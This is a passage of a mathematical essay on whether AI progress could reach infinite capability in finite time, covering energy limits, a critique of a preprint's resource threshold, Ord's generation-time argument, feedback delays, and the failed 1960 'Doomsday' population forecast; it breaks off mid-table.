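A fuel stock a thousand times larger would last only 230 years longer at 3% growth and 46 years longer at 15%, because how long it lasts grows only with the logarithm of its size. The conference abstract of *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* can therefore treat uncertainty about the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium as irrelevant to its conclusions. Even including the deuterium in the oceans, a fuel for nuclear fusion, does not change them.

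Renewable sources limit how much energy people can use each year. The Sun emits about 2 × 10^13 times as much energy as people use. Demand growing at 3% a year would reach the Sun's whole output in about 1,000 years, and at 15% in about 200. Further growth would require energy from other stars, and the speed of light limits how fast anyone could reach them.

The arithmetic is correct, but total electricity use is a long way from growing 15% a year. Data centres will use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. If their use then grew 14% a year and all other use grew 3%, data centres would not reach half the total until about 2063, and even then the total would be growing less than 9% a year. Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation shows that exponential growth in energy use must end, but not that it will end in depletion, because it takes the growth rate as given. In practice, scarcity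 would raise prices and slow demand well before a stock ran out.

Hyperbolic growth would reach the same limits sooner. If energy use started out growing at 3% a year but followed the power law with p = 1.2, the million-year stock in the table would run out in year 153 instead of year 344.

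## A published threshold for compute, data, energy and capital, checked step by step

The models so far have mostly dealt with compute, data and energy one at a time. In a November 2025 preprint, Jafari and colleagues combine all three with capital in one system and propose a single number to decide whether AI capability can reach infinity in finite time. Their results for a single equation are sound after one repair, but the threshold for the four resources is wrong and can give both false positives and false negatives.

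### The system and its threshold

In simpler letters than the preprint's, and without constants, capability I improves at the speed

dI/dt = I^p·C^a·D^b·E^c

where C is compute, D is data and E is energy. The exponent p measures the feedback from capability itself. It is the sum of a direct effect, q, and an effect through efficiency, since more capable AI may get more out of the same resources.

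Capital pays for the resources and follows the equation

dK/dt = r·K^ζ − δ·K − χ

This is the single-capital equation with one extra term, χ, for the cost of running AI systems and complying with rules. This cost rises with capability. Each year, separate fractions of the capital stock go into adding compute, data and energy. Each resource also incurs losses as it grows.

Jafari and colleagues then define a total elasticity:

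p + a·υ_C + b·υ_D + c·υ_E

Here υ_C is the percentage by which compute rises when capital rises by 1%, and υ_D and υ_E are the same for data and energy. The combinations of technology and policy that make the total exactly 1 form the paper's "critical manifold". According to Theorem 4 of the paper, blow-up is possible when the total is above 1 and power, bandwidth and memory are not limiting progress, and impossible when the total is 1 or less.

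In an invented example with p = 0.8, a = 0.3 and b = c = 0.1, all three resources grow in proportion to capital. The total elasticity is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.3, so the example is supercritical by this test.

### The criteria for one equation

Theorem 1 covers the case in which the speed of improvement is at least k·I^p, with p above 1, once capability has passed some level I₁. If capability starts at or above I₁, the theorem gives the usual blow-up time for a power law, and it is correct. If capability starts lower, the printed bound is

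(I₁^(1−p) − I₀^(1−p)) / (k(p−1))

This is always negative, because raising the higher level to a negative power gives the smaller number. With p = 2, k = 0.1, I₀ = 1 and I₁ = 2, the formula gives a blow-up time five years before the start.

The proof is wrong because it compares capability with a curve that starts at I₁, which is already above capability. A correct bound would be the time capability takes to reach I₁, plus I₁^(1−p)/(k(p−1)), which is five years in the example. The theorem doesn't guarantee that capability ever reaches I₁. If progress stopped at 1.5, there would be no blow-up, however strong the feedback above 2.

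Theorem 2 is correct as stated. It applies the integral condition to capability that grows at a speed of at most A(t)·f(I), where the pace A(t) may change over time. If the integral of 1/f is infinite and A(t) is bounded over any finite period, capability stays finite. The bound on A(t) becomes important when the resources themselves can go to infinity.

Jafari and colleagues mention versions of these results for improvement in discrete steps but omit them for brevity. These versions would need a further condition, since Ord shows that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the time per step rapidly approaches zero.

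### Elasticities with respect to the wrong variable

The power-law criterion depends on how much faster improvement becomes when capability rises by 1%. To count compute's contribution, we need to know how much compute rises when capability rises by 1%. Jafari and colleagues define the resource elasticities with respect to capability when they first introduce the total. In Theorem 4 they replace these with elasticities with respect to capital, but keep the threshold at 1.

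The two agree only if capital rises by 1% whenever capability rises by 1%. In general, the resource terms must be multiplied by the percentage change in capital that accompanies a 1% change in capability. Without this factor, the total includes all resource growth as feedback, even growth that AI did not cause.

Suppose that capital in the invented example grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year for reasons unrelated to AI. With capability starting at 1 and initially growing at 10% a year, the equation becomes

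dI/dt = 0.1·I^0.8·e^(0.1t)

and its solution is

I = (0.8 + 0.2·e^(0.1t))^5

Capability is about 4 after ten years and 26 million after fifty. It is finite at every date, although the example's total elasticity of 1.3 is supercritical. In the long run capability grows at 50% a year, so capital rises by 0.4% for each 1% rise in capability. The corrected total elasticity is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.

Along any exponential path, the speed of improvement is proportional to the level, so the elasticity of speed with respect to level must be 1. If a correct calculation gave a total of 1, we could infer only that growth is exponential, not what combination of feedback and outside investment produced it.

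### A theorem that contradicts itself

The same conclusion follows from Theorem 4 itself. In part (ii), Jafari and colleagues assume that firms can borrow only up to a multiple of their capital, that outside finance is costly, and that profit has diminishing returns to capital. They derive that capital grows at most exponentially.

If so, capital is finite at every date, and so are compute, data and energy, because capital pays for them. The resource term is then a pace A(t) that is bounded over any finite period, so by Theorem 2 capability can't blow up when p is at most 1. But part (iii) of Theorem 4 allows blow-up whenever the total exceeds 1, as in the example, where p is 0.8 and the resources supply the rest. Parts (ii) and (iii) therefore can't both be right. If part (ii) holds, the resources can change the date of a blow-up but can't cause one, and the threshold is p = 1.

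Part (ii) is doubtful because it treats the highest possible profit as a function of capital alone. In the preprint's production function, output can also rise with capability. If better AI generates more profit from the same equipment, profit at a given level of capital has no fixed maximum, and the exponential limit on capital no longer follows. The simpler capital equation has a related flaw. Capability enters it only through the cost χ, so better AI reduces capital accumulation, and the equation omits the loop in which AI's earnings fund its own improvement.

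We can restore the loop by letting capital grow at a speed proportional to I^y·K^ζ, where y measures how strongly capability raises investment. If the resources stay in proportion to capital and both p and ζ are below 1, the condition for blow-up is the loop gain derived earlier for capital and ideas:

y·(a + b + c) / ((1−p)(1−ζ)) > 1

In the invented example with ζ = 1/3, the loop gain is 3.75·y, so blow-up requires y to be above about 0.27. The preprint's total is 1.3 for every value of y, even when y is zero and AI earns nothing that could pay for more resources.

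A blow-up can also occur when the total elasticity is below the threshold. Suppose that p = 0, so that capability has no direct effect on its own improvement, and that y = 1, ζ = 0.6 and a + b + c = 0.5. The total elasticity is then only 0.5, but the loop gain is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, so capability and capital both become infinite. This would be the more dangerous error for anyone using the threshold as a safety test.

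### When capital itself becomes infinite

In one of the preprint's case studies, Jafari and colleagues drop the exponential limit on capital and assume that ζ is above 1. Capital then reaches infinity at a finite date T, as in the single-capital model. Compute rises with capital and speeds up the improvement of AI. They conclude in Result A2 that capability still stays finite if p is at most 1.

When p = 1, dI/dt = A(t)·I, where A(t) is the pace that compute supplies. The logarithm of capability I then rises by the integral of A(t), so if the integral goes to infinity as t approaches T, capability does too. For p below 1, the same argument works with a power of capability in place of its logarithm. Theorem 2 does not rule this out, because A(t) is not bounded up to T. Jafari and colleagues state just before Result A2 that the integral is infinite, so Result A2 is false.

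Whether the integral really is infinite depends on a, the exponent on compute. Near date T, capital grows like (T−t)^(−1/(ζ−1)). If compute is proportional to capital, the pace grows like

(T−t)^(−a/(ζ−1))

and its integral is infinite only if a is at least ζ − 1. With a smaller exponent, compute has too little influence in the short time that remains, and capability is still finite when capital reaches infinity.

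The preprint's equation, however, adds compute each year in proportion to the capital stock, so compute is roughly the accumulated total of past capital and isn't proportional to current capital. As capital approaches blow-up with ζ between 1 and 2, compute grows only like K^(2−ζ), which raises the required exponent from ζ − 1 to (ζ−1)/(2−ζ). If ζ is 2, compute rises too slowly for any exponent to be enough, and if ζ is above 2, compute stays finite. Compute would keep pace with capital if firms spent a fixed share of each year's new investment on it, which is the assumption behind the loop gain for several purchased inputs.

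The next table shows how much this matters when p = 1, ζ = 1.5, there is no depreciation and everything starts at 1. Capital becomes infinite in year 10, and capability initially grows at 10% a year.

| Exponent on compute, a | Capability in year 10 if compute is proportional to capital | Capability in year 10 if compute accumulates from capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 | 4.2 |
| 0.4 | 148 | 5.3 |
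| 0.5 | infinite | 7.4 |
| 0.8 | infinite | 148 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

In the top row, capability has risen only 12-fold or fourfold by year 10, when capital becomes infinite. The model is still singular, because capital is undefined after that date and the solution ends there.

The companion Result A1, for p above 1, has the same gap. It states that capability blows up no later than capital, but an infinite resource does not guarantee infinite capability by the same date, even when capability feedback is superlinear. For example, with p = 1.2, a = 0.3 and compute proportional to capital, capability has reached only 32 by year 10.

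### What a cap on power does

Jafari and colleagues argue that physical limits can rule out blow-up. Landauer's limit caps the number of bits that a data centre with a fixed power supply can erase each second, and they assume that each erased bit adds at most a fixed amount of capability. If this assumption is taken literally, capability could grow no faster than linearly under a fixed power supply, so it could not become infinite in finite time.

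Their equation is weaker than that, because it multiplies the limit by a factor that increases with capability:

dI/dt ≤ I^q × (a limit proportional to usable power)

The efficiency effect drops out because the limit already covers any gain in how well AI uses its resources, which leaves the direct effect, q. By Theorem 2, a cap on power prevents blow-up if q is at most 1, even if efficiency gains would otherwise have pushed p above 1 or capital and compute would otherwise have gone to infinity.

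If q is above 1, a cap only delays blow-up, because it limits the coefficient in the power law and leaves the exponent unchanged. If improvement runs at the limit, halving the available power doubles the time to blow-up, for example from 50 years to 100.

Such a path is physically strange. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts at room temperature can erase at most about 5.5 × 10^37 bits in 50 years. To reach infinite capability with a finite number of erasures, the gain from each erased bit would have to increase without limit. Most people would reject that assumption, but Landauer's limit doesn't exclude it, because the limit applies only to the energy needed to erase a bit, not to the capability gained. The conclusion that power caps block blow-up therefore depends on an assumption about q that doesn't follow from the physics.

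### The proposed test on measured series

The preprint's most useful idea is to measure the exponents instead of assuming them. Little work of this kind exists. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of self-improving systems, Chen (2026) calls measurement good enough for governance the field's "most underpopulated niche".

Jafari and colleagues propose two estimates. For the first, an analyst plots the logarithm of the speed of improvement against the logarithm of capability and fits a line over a moving window of time. The slope estimates the feedback exponent, and if it exceeds 1 by more than the statistical error, the data support superlinear feedback. The second builds the total elasticity from its parts, using figures for chip production, power supply, data and spending. Blow-up counts as possible if the total is above 1 and no physical limit is holding progress back.

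Neither estimate separates feedback from outside growth. Suppose that p is exactly 1 and that resources growing for unrelated reasons raise the growth rate of capability by 10% a year. Theorem 2 then rules out blow-up, but both estimates can still point to the singular regime. The slope is 1 + 0.1/g, where g is the current growth rate of capability, so it is 1.2 when capability grows at 50% a year. The total elasticity is 1.5 if the exponents on resources add up to 0.5 and resources keep pace with capital.

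An investment slump could raise the estimated total in the second estimate even if the feedback did not strengthen. This estimate limits the elasticity of energy, for example, to the growth rate of power supply divided by the growth rate of capital. If capital grows at 40% a year and power at 10%, the limit is 0.25. If investment then slumps and capital grows at only 5%, while power stations already under construction keep power growing at 10%, the limit rises to 2, although another result in the preprint caps it at 1.

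The test is also unreliable for establishing safety, because failing to show that the slope exceeds 1 is weak evidence that it doesn't, especially with few or noisy data. Jafari and colleagues treat such a failure as part of a certificate that blow-up will not happen, alongside the condition in Theorem 2. But if that condition holds, it rules out blow-up by itself, so the regression adds nothing. Elsewhere they use a better rule, which requires the upper end of the confidence interval for the total to be at most 1. Their summary of the decision rule also contains a misprint. It divides by the physical limit instead of multiplying, which would imply that more power slows progress. They warn about this error in an earlier section.

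By their formula, telling an exponent of 1.2 from 1 takes about 39 independent observations, and telling 1.05 from 1 takes about 620. These figures assume that the measured speed is typically off by a factor of 1.65, that capability in the window typically differs from its average by a factor of 2.7, and that the test has a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection.

### A capability score with a maximum

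The test also requires a number for capability. Jafari and colleagues calculate this score from a model's loss on a benchmark, and it increases as the loss falls further below a reference value. The loss cannot fall below some floor, which is at least zero. If the reference loss is 4 and the floor is 1.7, for example, the improvement can never exceed 2.3. The maximum score is then 2.3 if the score equals the improvement, or about 10 if it equals e raised to the power of the improvement.

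Any score that has a value at the floor has a finite maximum of this kind and cannot blow up. Superlinear feedback could appear over part of the data, but it could not continue at all higher levels, which Theorem 1 requires it to do. For such a score, the answer to the preprint's main question is therefore no, regardless of the data.

An algebra error hides this problem. Jafari and colleagues assume that the slope of the loss curve shrinks like Z^(−ρ−1), where Z is the combined effort from all resources. If effort grows exponentially, the yearly fall in loss is proportional to Z^(−ρ), but they get Z^(1−ρ), which is too large by a factor of Z. With ρ = 0.3, a tenfold increase in effort should halve the yearly improvement, but their formula makes it five times as large. The corrected exponents on compute, data and energy are negative unless the score stretches the scale enough to compensate,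 because progress has to slow down as loss approaches its floor.

One could choose a score without a maximum, such as 1 divided by the difference between the loss and its minimum. An infinite score would then mean only that the loss had reached its minimum, and the measured exponents would depend on the scoring scale.

A usable estimate of p would require a measure of capability that can keep rising, and observations where capability differs but compute, data and energy are the same. Jafari and colleagues define each exponent as the effect of one variable with the others held fixed, but historical series rarely provide such comparisons because the resources and the models have grown together. A laboratory could make them by giving successive AI systems the same research problem, chips and data, and recording how much each system speeds up the next improvement.

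## Delays between investment and improvement

In a differential-equation model, each improvement immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, a company must train a new AI model, or make and install better chips, before it benefits from a discovery. In August 2026, Ord argued that these delays make blow-up much harder than the standard models imply. He calls the length of one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time", a term that biologists and physicists use for populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

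### The same rule with and without steps

Take the power-law equation dx/dt = x², with x starting at 1. Its solution, x = 1/(1−t), becomes infinite at time 1.

Now suppose x improves only once per unit of time, by the same rule:

next x = x + x²

Starting from 1, x takes the values 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. After ten steps it has 209 digits, but it is still finite, because each step adds a finite number to a finite number. x would also stay finite under a rule steeper than x².

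The two versions differ because only the continuous one compounds within the step. In the continuous version, x reaches 2 at time 0.5, and growth in the second half of the step builds on that gain. In the stepwise version, x stays at 1 until the step ends.

Superexponential growth never leads to blow-up if it happens in steps of fixed length. Doubling times still shrink, as they do in the continuous version. The average doubling time is 1 in the first step, then 0.63, 0.36 and 0.18, and it approaches zero. Ord therefore wants AI companies to measure generation times separately, and suggests that governments might require them to report the figures for the main stages of training.

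### The discrete-step theorem

Blow-up is still possible in discrete steps if the steps get shorter. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth loop and Δₙ the amount by which that loop raises capability. Ord's theorem states that capability blows up exactly when two conditions hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total
- the improvements Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ + … add up to infinity

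If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many loops can finish by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite at that date. If the improvements add up to a finite total, capability never exceeds the starting level plus that total. If the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to infinity, infinitely many loops finish within that total time, and together they raise capability past every finite level.

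Finite-time blow-up requires both that capability grow without limit and that the loop times have a finite total. Suppose the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits. It never blows up in finite time, because the loop times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, have no finite total. Now suppose the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. The loop times add up to about 101 years, but the gains have no finite total, so capability is infinite by then even though each loop adds less than the one before.

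### Solomonoff's example with a minimum generation time

Ord illustrates the theorem with an example from Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In this example, computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the research that makes this possible. Once computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years in total.

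Infinitely many generations of machines could fit into a finite time even if speed did not double with each one. As Ord recounts, the computer scientist Hans Moravec found that it would be enough for the nth generation to be n² times as fast as the first. The generation times would then be 2, 0.5, 0.22 years and so on, which add up to 3.3 years. If the nth generation were only n times as fast, the total would be infinite.

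Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero, because each kind of improvement probably takes some minimum time. The next table shows Solomonoff's example with a minimum doubling time of either three months or one year. Speed starts at 1.

| Year | No minimum | Minimum of three months | Minimum of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
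| 4 | infinite | 32 | 8 |
| 5 | no value | 512 | 16 |
| 10 | no value | 537 million | 512 |

With a minimum generation time of three months, growth eventually becomes exponential, with speed rising 16-fold a year. With a minimum of one year, speed eventually only doubles each year. Neither case blows up, but by year 10 the speeds differ by a factor of about a million, so anyone preparing for such growth would need to know the minimum generation time.

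A minimum generation time leads to exponential growth here because each loop multiplies speed by the same factor. If each loop added a fixed amount, growth would become linear. If the factor kept rising, as in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, growth would remain superexponential.

Ord considers the exponential case plausible and uses it to divide an intelligence explosion into phases:

- Phase 0: people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
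- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so growth is superexponential.
- Phase 2: generation times stop falling, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
- Phase 3: capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In the table's three-month case, phase 1 ends before year 4, and phase 2 could then be short. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that chips could improve about a million-fold before they approach Landauer's limit. Improving 16-fold a year, they would reach that point before year 8.

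These phases do not make an intelligence explosion safe. Ord points out that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would compress a decade of progress into each year.

### A fixed delay in a continuous model

Delays can also enter a differential equation directly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* adds one to the equation for software research. The difficulty of finding ideas depends on today's software, but the AI researchers run on software from a time D ago:

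dA/dt = c·A(t)^φ·A(t−D)^λ

Any fixed delay rules out blow-up, however high the returns to research. To see why, let B = A^(1−φ), with φ below 1. The equation becomes

dB/dt = C·B(t−D)^r

where C is a constant and r is λ/(1−φ), as before. If the delay is three months, the right-hand side for the first three months depends only on the past, which is finite, so B rises by a finite amount. The same is then true of the next three months, and of every later period.

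If r is above 1, the logarithm of A grows exponentially in the long run, by a factor of r per delay. With a delay of three months and r = 1.39, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software that was a thousand times as efficient as at the start would be a million times as efficient about half a year later. Blow-up is impossible in this model, but growth this fast would still worry a regulator.

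A delay can also matter long before efficiency gets that high. In the earlier example with λ = 1.40 and φ = −0.01, efficiency rises 370-fold in about 17 months if feedback is instant. Numerical solutions of the delayed equation with the same coefficient show the same rise taking just under 24 months with a one-month delay and about 33 months with a three-month delay. The example sets the coefficient from the current pace of progress, so these figures overstate the slowdown if that pace already reflects such delays.

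### How long each loop takes

Improvements to AI take anywhere from seconds to decades to feed back into research. The following times are rough estimates by Forethought and Ord.

| Step | Time | Loop it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the software that directs a model, or fine-tuning the model | seconds to months | software |
| Training a new leading model | about 3 months | software |
| Introducing new technology into chip plants | months | chip technology |
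| Producing a stock of new chips | many months | chip technology |
| Building a chip plant | years | chip production |
| Replacing the current method of printing the most advanced chips | decades | chip technology |

The economic loop, in which AI revenue pays for more computing, has further delays. New chips need a data centre with a grid connection, and sometimes a new power station. These projects can take years, and the IEA's evidence on slow grid connections and scarce gas turbines suggests that getting electricity is often the slowest part. These delays don't affect a software loop that runs on existing chips.

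Growth can be fast even when the generation time is long. If each cycle of the chip-production loop took three years and multiplied output by 2.2, output would grow by 30% a year. But the loop could not respond to a sudden advance in software within a year or two, which is why Forethought expects an explosion that depends on new chip plants to be the least sudden kind.

According to Forethought, companies would first pursue the improvements with the shortest delays and turn to slower ones as these ran out. They would also try to shorten the delays. Blow-up requires generation times to keep falling, so the shift towards slower improvements would make it less likely. Ord argues that an AI system can redesign the software that directs it within seconds, but that the gains would probably run out quickly if the underlying model stayed the same.

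### When a continuous model is close enough

One reply to Ord is that many short loops overlap, so progress is nearly continuous even though each loop takes time. A laboratory starts looking for its next discovery before the last one has taken effect. Ord gives the example of a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone, but a continuous model describes the result well enough for most purposes.

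*The Singularity Has a Distribution* supports part of this reply. Its main model has no delay, and improvements arrive at random, but more often as software gets better. In this model, many small improvements behave almost like continuous progress. With the same returns as above and a slightly different definition of the initial doubling time, the continuous equation blows up after 16.7 months. If each improvement raises efficiency by 1%, the average blow-up time is also 16.7 months, and 90% of outcomes fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the average is 19 months and the 90% range is 10 to 32 months.

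This model blows up only because the time between improvements can shrink to zero. Dividing improvements into smaller steps makes progress smoother but does not remove a minimum delay.

The average delay is also less important than it seems. Suppose that improvements take effect after varying times, some almost immediately and others much later, with an average delay of D. If longer delays become exponentially rarer, the power-law equation dx/dt = x^p turns into

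D·(d²x/dt²) + dx/dt = x^p

If x is positive and rising, the model blows up for any p above 1, however large D is. A fixed delay of three months rules out blow-up, but blow-up remains possible if the delay only averages three months and some improvements take effect at once. Every real improvement takes some time, if only seconds, so the real process could not reach infinity. It could still follow a blow-up curve for a long way if the fastest feedback loops produced enough of the progress.

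Progress could follow the curve until the doubling time falls to the generation time. In the example with r = 1.39, the third doubling would take 2.6 months, so with a generation time of three months the continuous model is unreliable by then. With a generation time of one day, the model remains usable for about 18 doublings, which raise efficiency about 260,000-fold. The reply is therefore strong if most progress comes from changes that take effect within days, and weak if AI systems have to be retrained from scratch.

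Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined retraining before Ord's paper appeared. Its median estimate is that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time, which they can do by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, the extra doubling makes acceleration take twice as long.

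Forethought's simulations show a larger effect. When software efficiency initially doubles about every month and the first training run takes 100 days, retraining roughly triples the time to infinity, for instance from 5 months to 16. When the first run takes 30 days, retraining roughly doubles it. The simple calculation gives a smaller delay because it assumes that developers have already shortened their training runs by the time AI takes over the research.

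Both calculations still allow blow-up, because they let training get faster without limit. Cutting a run from three months to one day by Forethought's method would use up between six and seven doublings of efficiency, which seems possible. But training involves many steps that must run in sequence, and developers need time to test the result. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow progress much more if developers cannot divide the work among enough chips. The generation time would then reach Ord's minimum while software still had plenty of room to improve.

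## What an infinite value would mean and whether data could show it coming

### A date for infinite population

The best-known forecast of a real-world blow-up is for world population. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted an equation to population estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

They started from the observation that most animals compete when numbers rise, so growth slows. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hazards and improving living conditions. The growth rate should then rise with the population N:

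dN/dt = a·N^(1+1/k)

They fitted this to 24 estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958. The best value of k was 0.99, which makes the exponent about 2.01. The solution is

N = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

so the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, and the margin of error on the date was five and a half years. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years.

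The curve failed slowly. It required annual population growth to keep rising, to 1.8% in 1973, 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then declined. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) gives 1973 as the last year on track, which is roughly when actual growth fell below the required rate. But by then the population was larger than the curve predicted, and it was still larger in 1994, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* By 2000 the curve was about 0.7 billion too high. For January 2026 it gives 205 billion people, while the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

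The forecast failed because birth rates fell, which broke the feedback loop between people and ideas, as Alexander (2019) argues in *1960*. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for families of little more than two children, so they had partly wanted the forecast to fail.

The margin of five and a half years covered only the uncertainty in fitting the curve and assumed that the equation would continue to hold. Nothing in nearly two thousand years of data, over which the population grew almost 30-fold, showed that the equation would fail within a few decades.

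### Whether infinity discredits a model

Solow rejected increasing returns to capital because they led to infinite output. A report on explosive growth from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy lists this among several objections, but still concludes that world output could plausibly grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. For that to happen, growth would have to keep accelerating only until it is about ten times as fast as today, not until output becomes infinite.

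Ord defends such models by arguing that they need to hold only over a limited range. Exponential growth usefully describes the early stages of many processes that later level off, even though it would eventually fill the universe if it continued. Hyperbolic growth can be useful in the same way. It will probably stop fitting sooner than an exponential would, but it may have covered a larger range of capability by then. Physicists often treat an infinite value as a sign that an effect they left out must take over before that point.

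A ceiling can be invisible almost until the process reaches it. Suppose x starts at 1 and follows dx/dt = 0.1·x², which blows up in year 10. Now add a factor that stops growth at one million:

dx/dt = 0.1·x²·(1 − x/1,000,000)

In this process, x reaches 1,000 less than an hour after it does in the first one, so the first equation predicts that time accurately enough for practical purposes. Here x passes half a million about an hour after year 10, when it is already infinite in the first process, and then levels off.

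The defence works only if the modeller can say where the range ends. Otherwise any failure can count as the end of the range, and the model predicts very little. The population curve also fails when extended backwards, because it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Its good fit to the data in between did not make it a good guide to the next 66 years.

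Ord lists silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data as things that could each reach their limits well before intelligence as such does, which could end the acceleration in AI. The models in this literature don't include an estimate of which limit comes first, so we can't tell from them how much of a predicted acceleration would happen.

### Measures that can reach infinity harmlessly

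Some infinite values make sense. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. This measure becomes infinite if a system stops making mistakes, even though its accuracy has only risen to 100%.

Take a system that fails at one task in ten, and suppose its failure rate falls by one percentage point a year.

| Year | Failure rate | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
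| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 5% | 20 |
| 9 | 1% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0% | infinite |

The last column follows dx/dt = x²/100 exactly, which is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2. The middle column changes linearly. Both columns describe the same improvement, which does not speed up when measured by the failure rate.

Ord compares this with black holes. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the black hole's outer boundary. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates, while the one at the centre remained whichever coordinates they used.

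METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, is somewhat like a time between failures. Ord points out that it could become infinite if a system could do the kinds of computer work in METR's tests at any length without failing. Such a system might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, and other systems might do the same tasks with far less computing. He also doubts that an infinite time horizon would speed up the feedback loop, because it measures how long a system can work, not how fast.

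The same applies to computational efficiency. Unlimited efficiency would solve many problems, but current methods train AI systems best where a program can check the answer. In other fields, a system with unlimited computing power might still be no better than a person.

### The exponent depends on the scale

Even when a blow-up is real, the exponent that a researcher measures depends on the scale. Take dx/dt = x², where a 1% rise in x always makes growth 2% faster, so the elasticity is 2. Now measure the same process by u = log x. Dividing dx/dt by x gives

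du/dt = x = e^u

A 1% rise in u = log x raises e^u by about u%, so the elasticity is u. It is 0.7 when x is 2, 2 when x is 7.4 and 4.6 when x is 100. x and log x become infinite on the same date, but a researcher who measured log x near x = 2 would find an exponent below 1 and might conclude that the process would not blow up.

This matters for AI because few measures of capability have a natural scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithms of a measure of strength based on the odds of winning, so chess programs have improved roughly linearly when measured by rating and exponentially when measured by the odds.

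Ord shows that replacing a measure with its logarithm cannot change whether a blow-up occurs, because when one grows without limit, so does the other. It can change whether growth is faster than exponential. Switching to a different measure can change whether a blow-up occurs if the two measures do not rise together without limit, as with time between failures and accuracy, or skill at one task and skill at many.

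### What a finite stretch of data can show

Ord's series with monthly growth of 10%, 20% and 30% shows how misleading a short record can be. A power law fitted to the growth rates in the first and third months would have an exponent of about 3.8, and the fitted curve would reach infinity before the end of the fourth month. If growth instead keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure is about 310 times its initial level after a year and remains finite at every later date.

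In the continuous version of this series, the logarithm of x is proportional to the square of time. The rule for its speed is then

dx/dt = 0.45·x·√(log x)

This grows more slowly than x·log x, which itself fails the general test for blow-up. The estimated exponent is large at the start only because √(log x) rises steeply near x = 1, and the exponent falls towards 1 as x grows.

The general test for blow-up depends on how fast improvement would be at every level up to infinity, but even a long record covers only the levels already reached. Whatever the data show, progress above the highest observed level could slow, or it could accelerate enough to blow up. Nobody can prove or rule out a future blow-up from data without assuming something about how the speed of improvement depends on the level.

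The history of economic growth shows how much depends on this assumption. Open Philanthropy's report notes that a power law fits estimates of world output back to 10,000 BCE and reaches infinity by 2047. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Yet output per person in the richest countries has grown steadily at roughly 2% a year for about 150 years. The report gives more weight to this steady trend for the near future, because the data behind it are better and more recent, and to the long acceleration over longer periods.

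Data can still show whether the exponent is above 1 over the observed range on a stated scale, and whether it has been rising. An exponent above 1 is some evidence that a blow-up is coming, though Ord considers that evidence limited without figures for generation times.

Fast progress is a poor substitute for these measurements. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one for an epidemic. It is the strength of the feedback from AI to later research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, a small gain in AI's research ability leads to larger gains in later development cycles. More computing or more staff can speed up progress without changing this number.

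A reproduction number just above 1 would also be hard to notice. Suppose research gets harder at a rate of 100% a year, a gain takes six months to feed back, and the reproduction number is 1.1. An extra gain then grows by about 6.5% a year and takes nearly 11 years to double, which is too slow for any benchmark to reveal. Measuring one laboratory may not be enough, because laboratories learn from one another. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own and pass gains to each other with a strength of 0.5, the number for the pair is 1.1.

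### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for the whole economy. His model combines labour with "information capital", which becomes more productive at a fixed rate. If capital substitutes for labour with an elasticity above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100% and growth accelerates. With an elasticity of 1.25 and productivity rising by 10% a year, growth becomes enormous after about 70 years.

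Nordhaus defines a "singularity" as growth above 20% a year. Output is still finite at every date, as in Trammell and Korinek's case of steadily improving machines. His tests therefore check for accelerating growth and cannot show whether it is leading to a blow-up.

| Sign of acceleration | US data up to about 2015 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour with an elasticity above 1 | Elasticity close to 1 | ambiguous |
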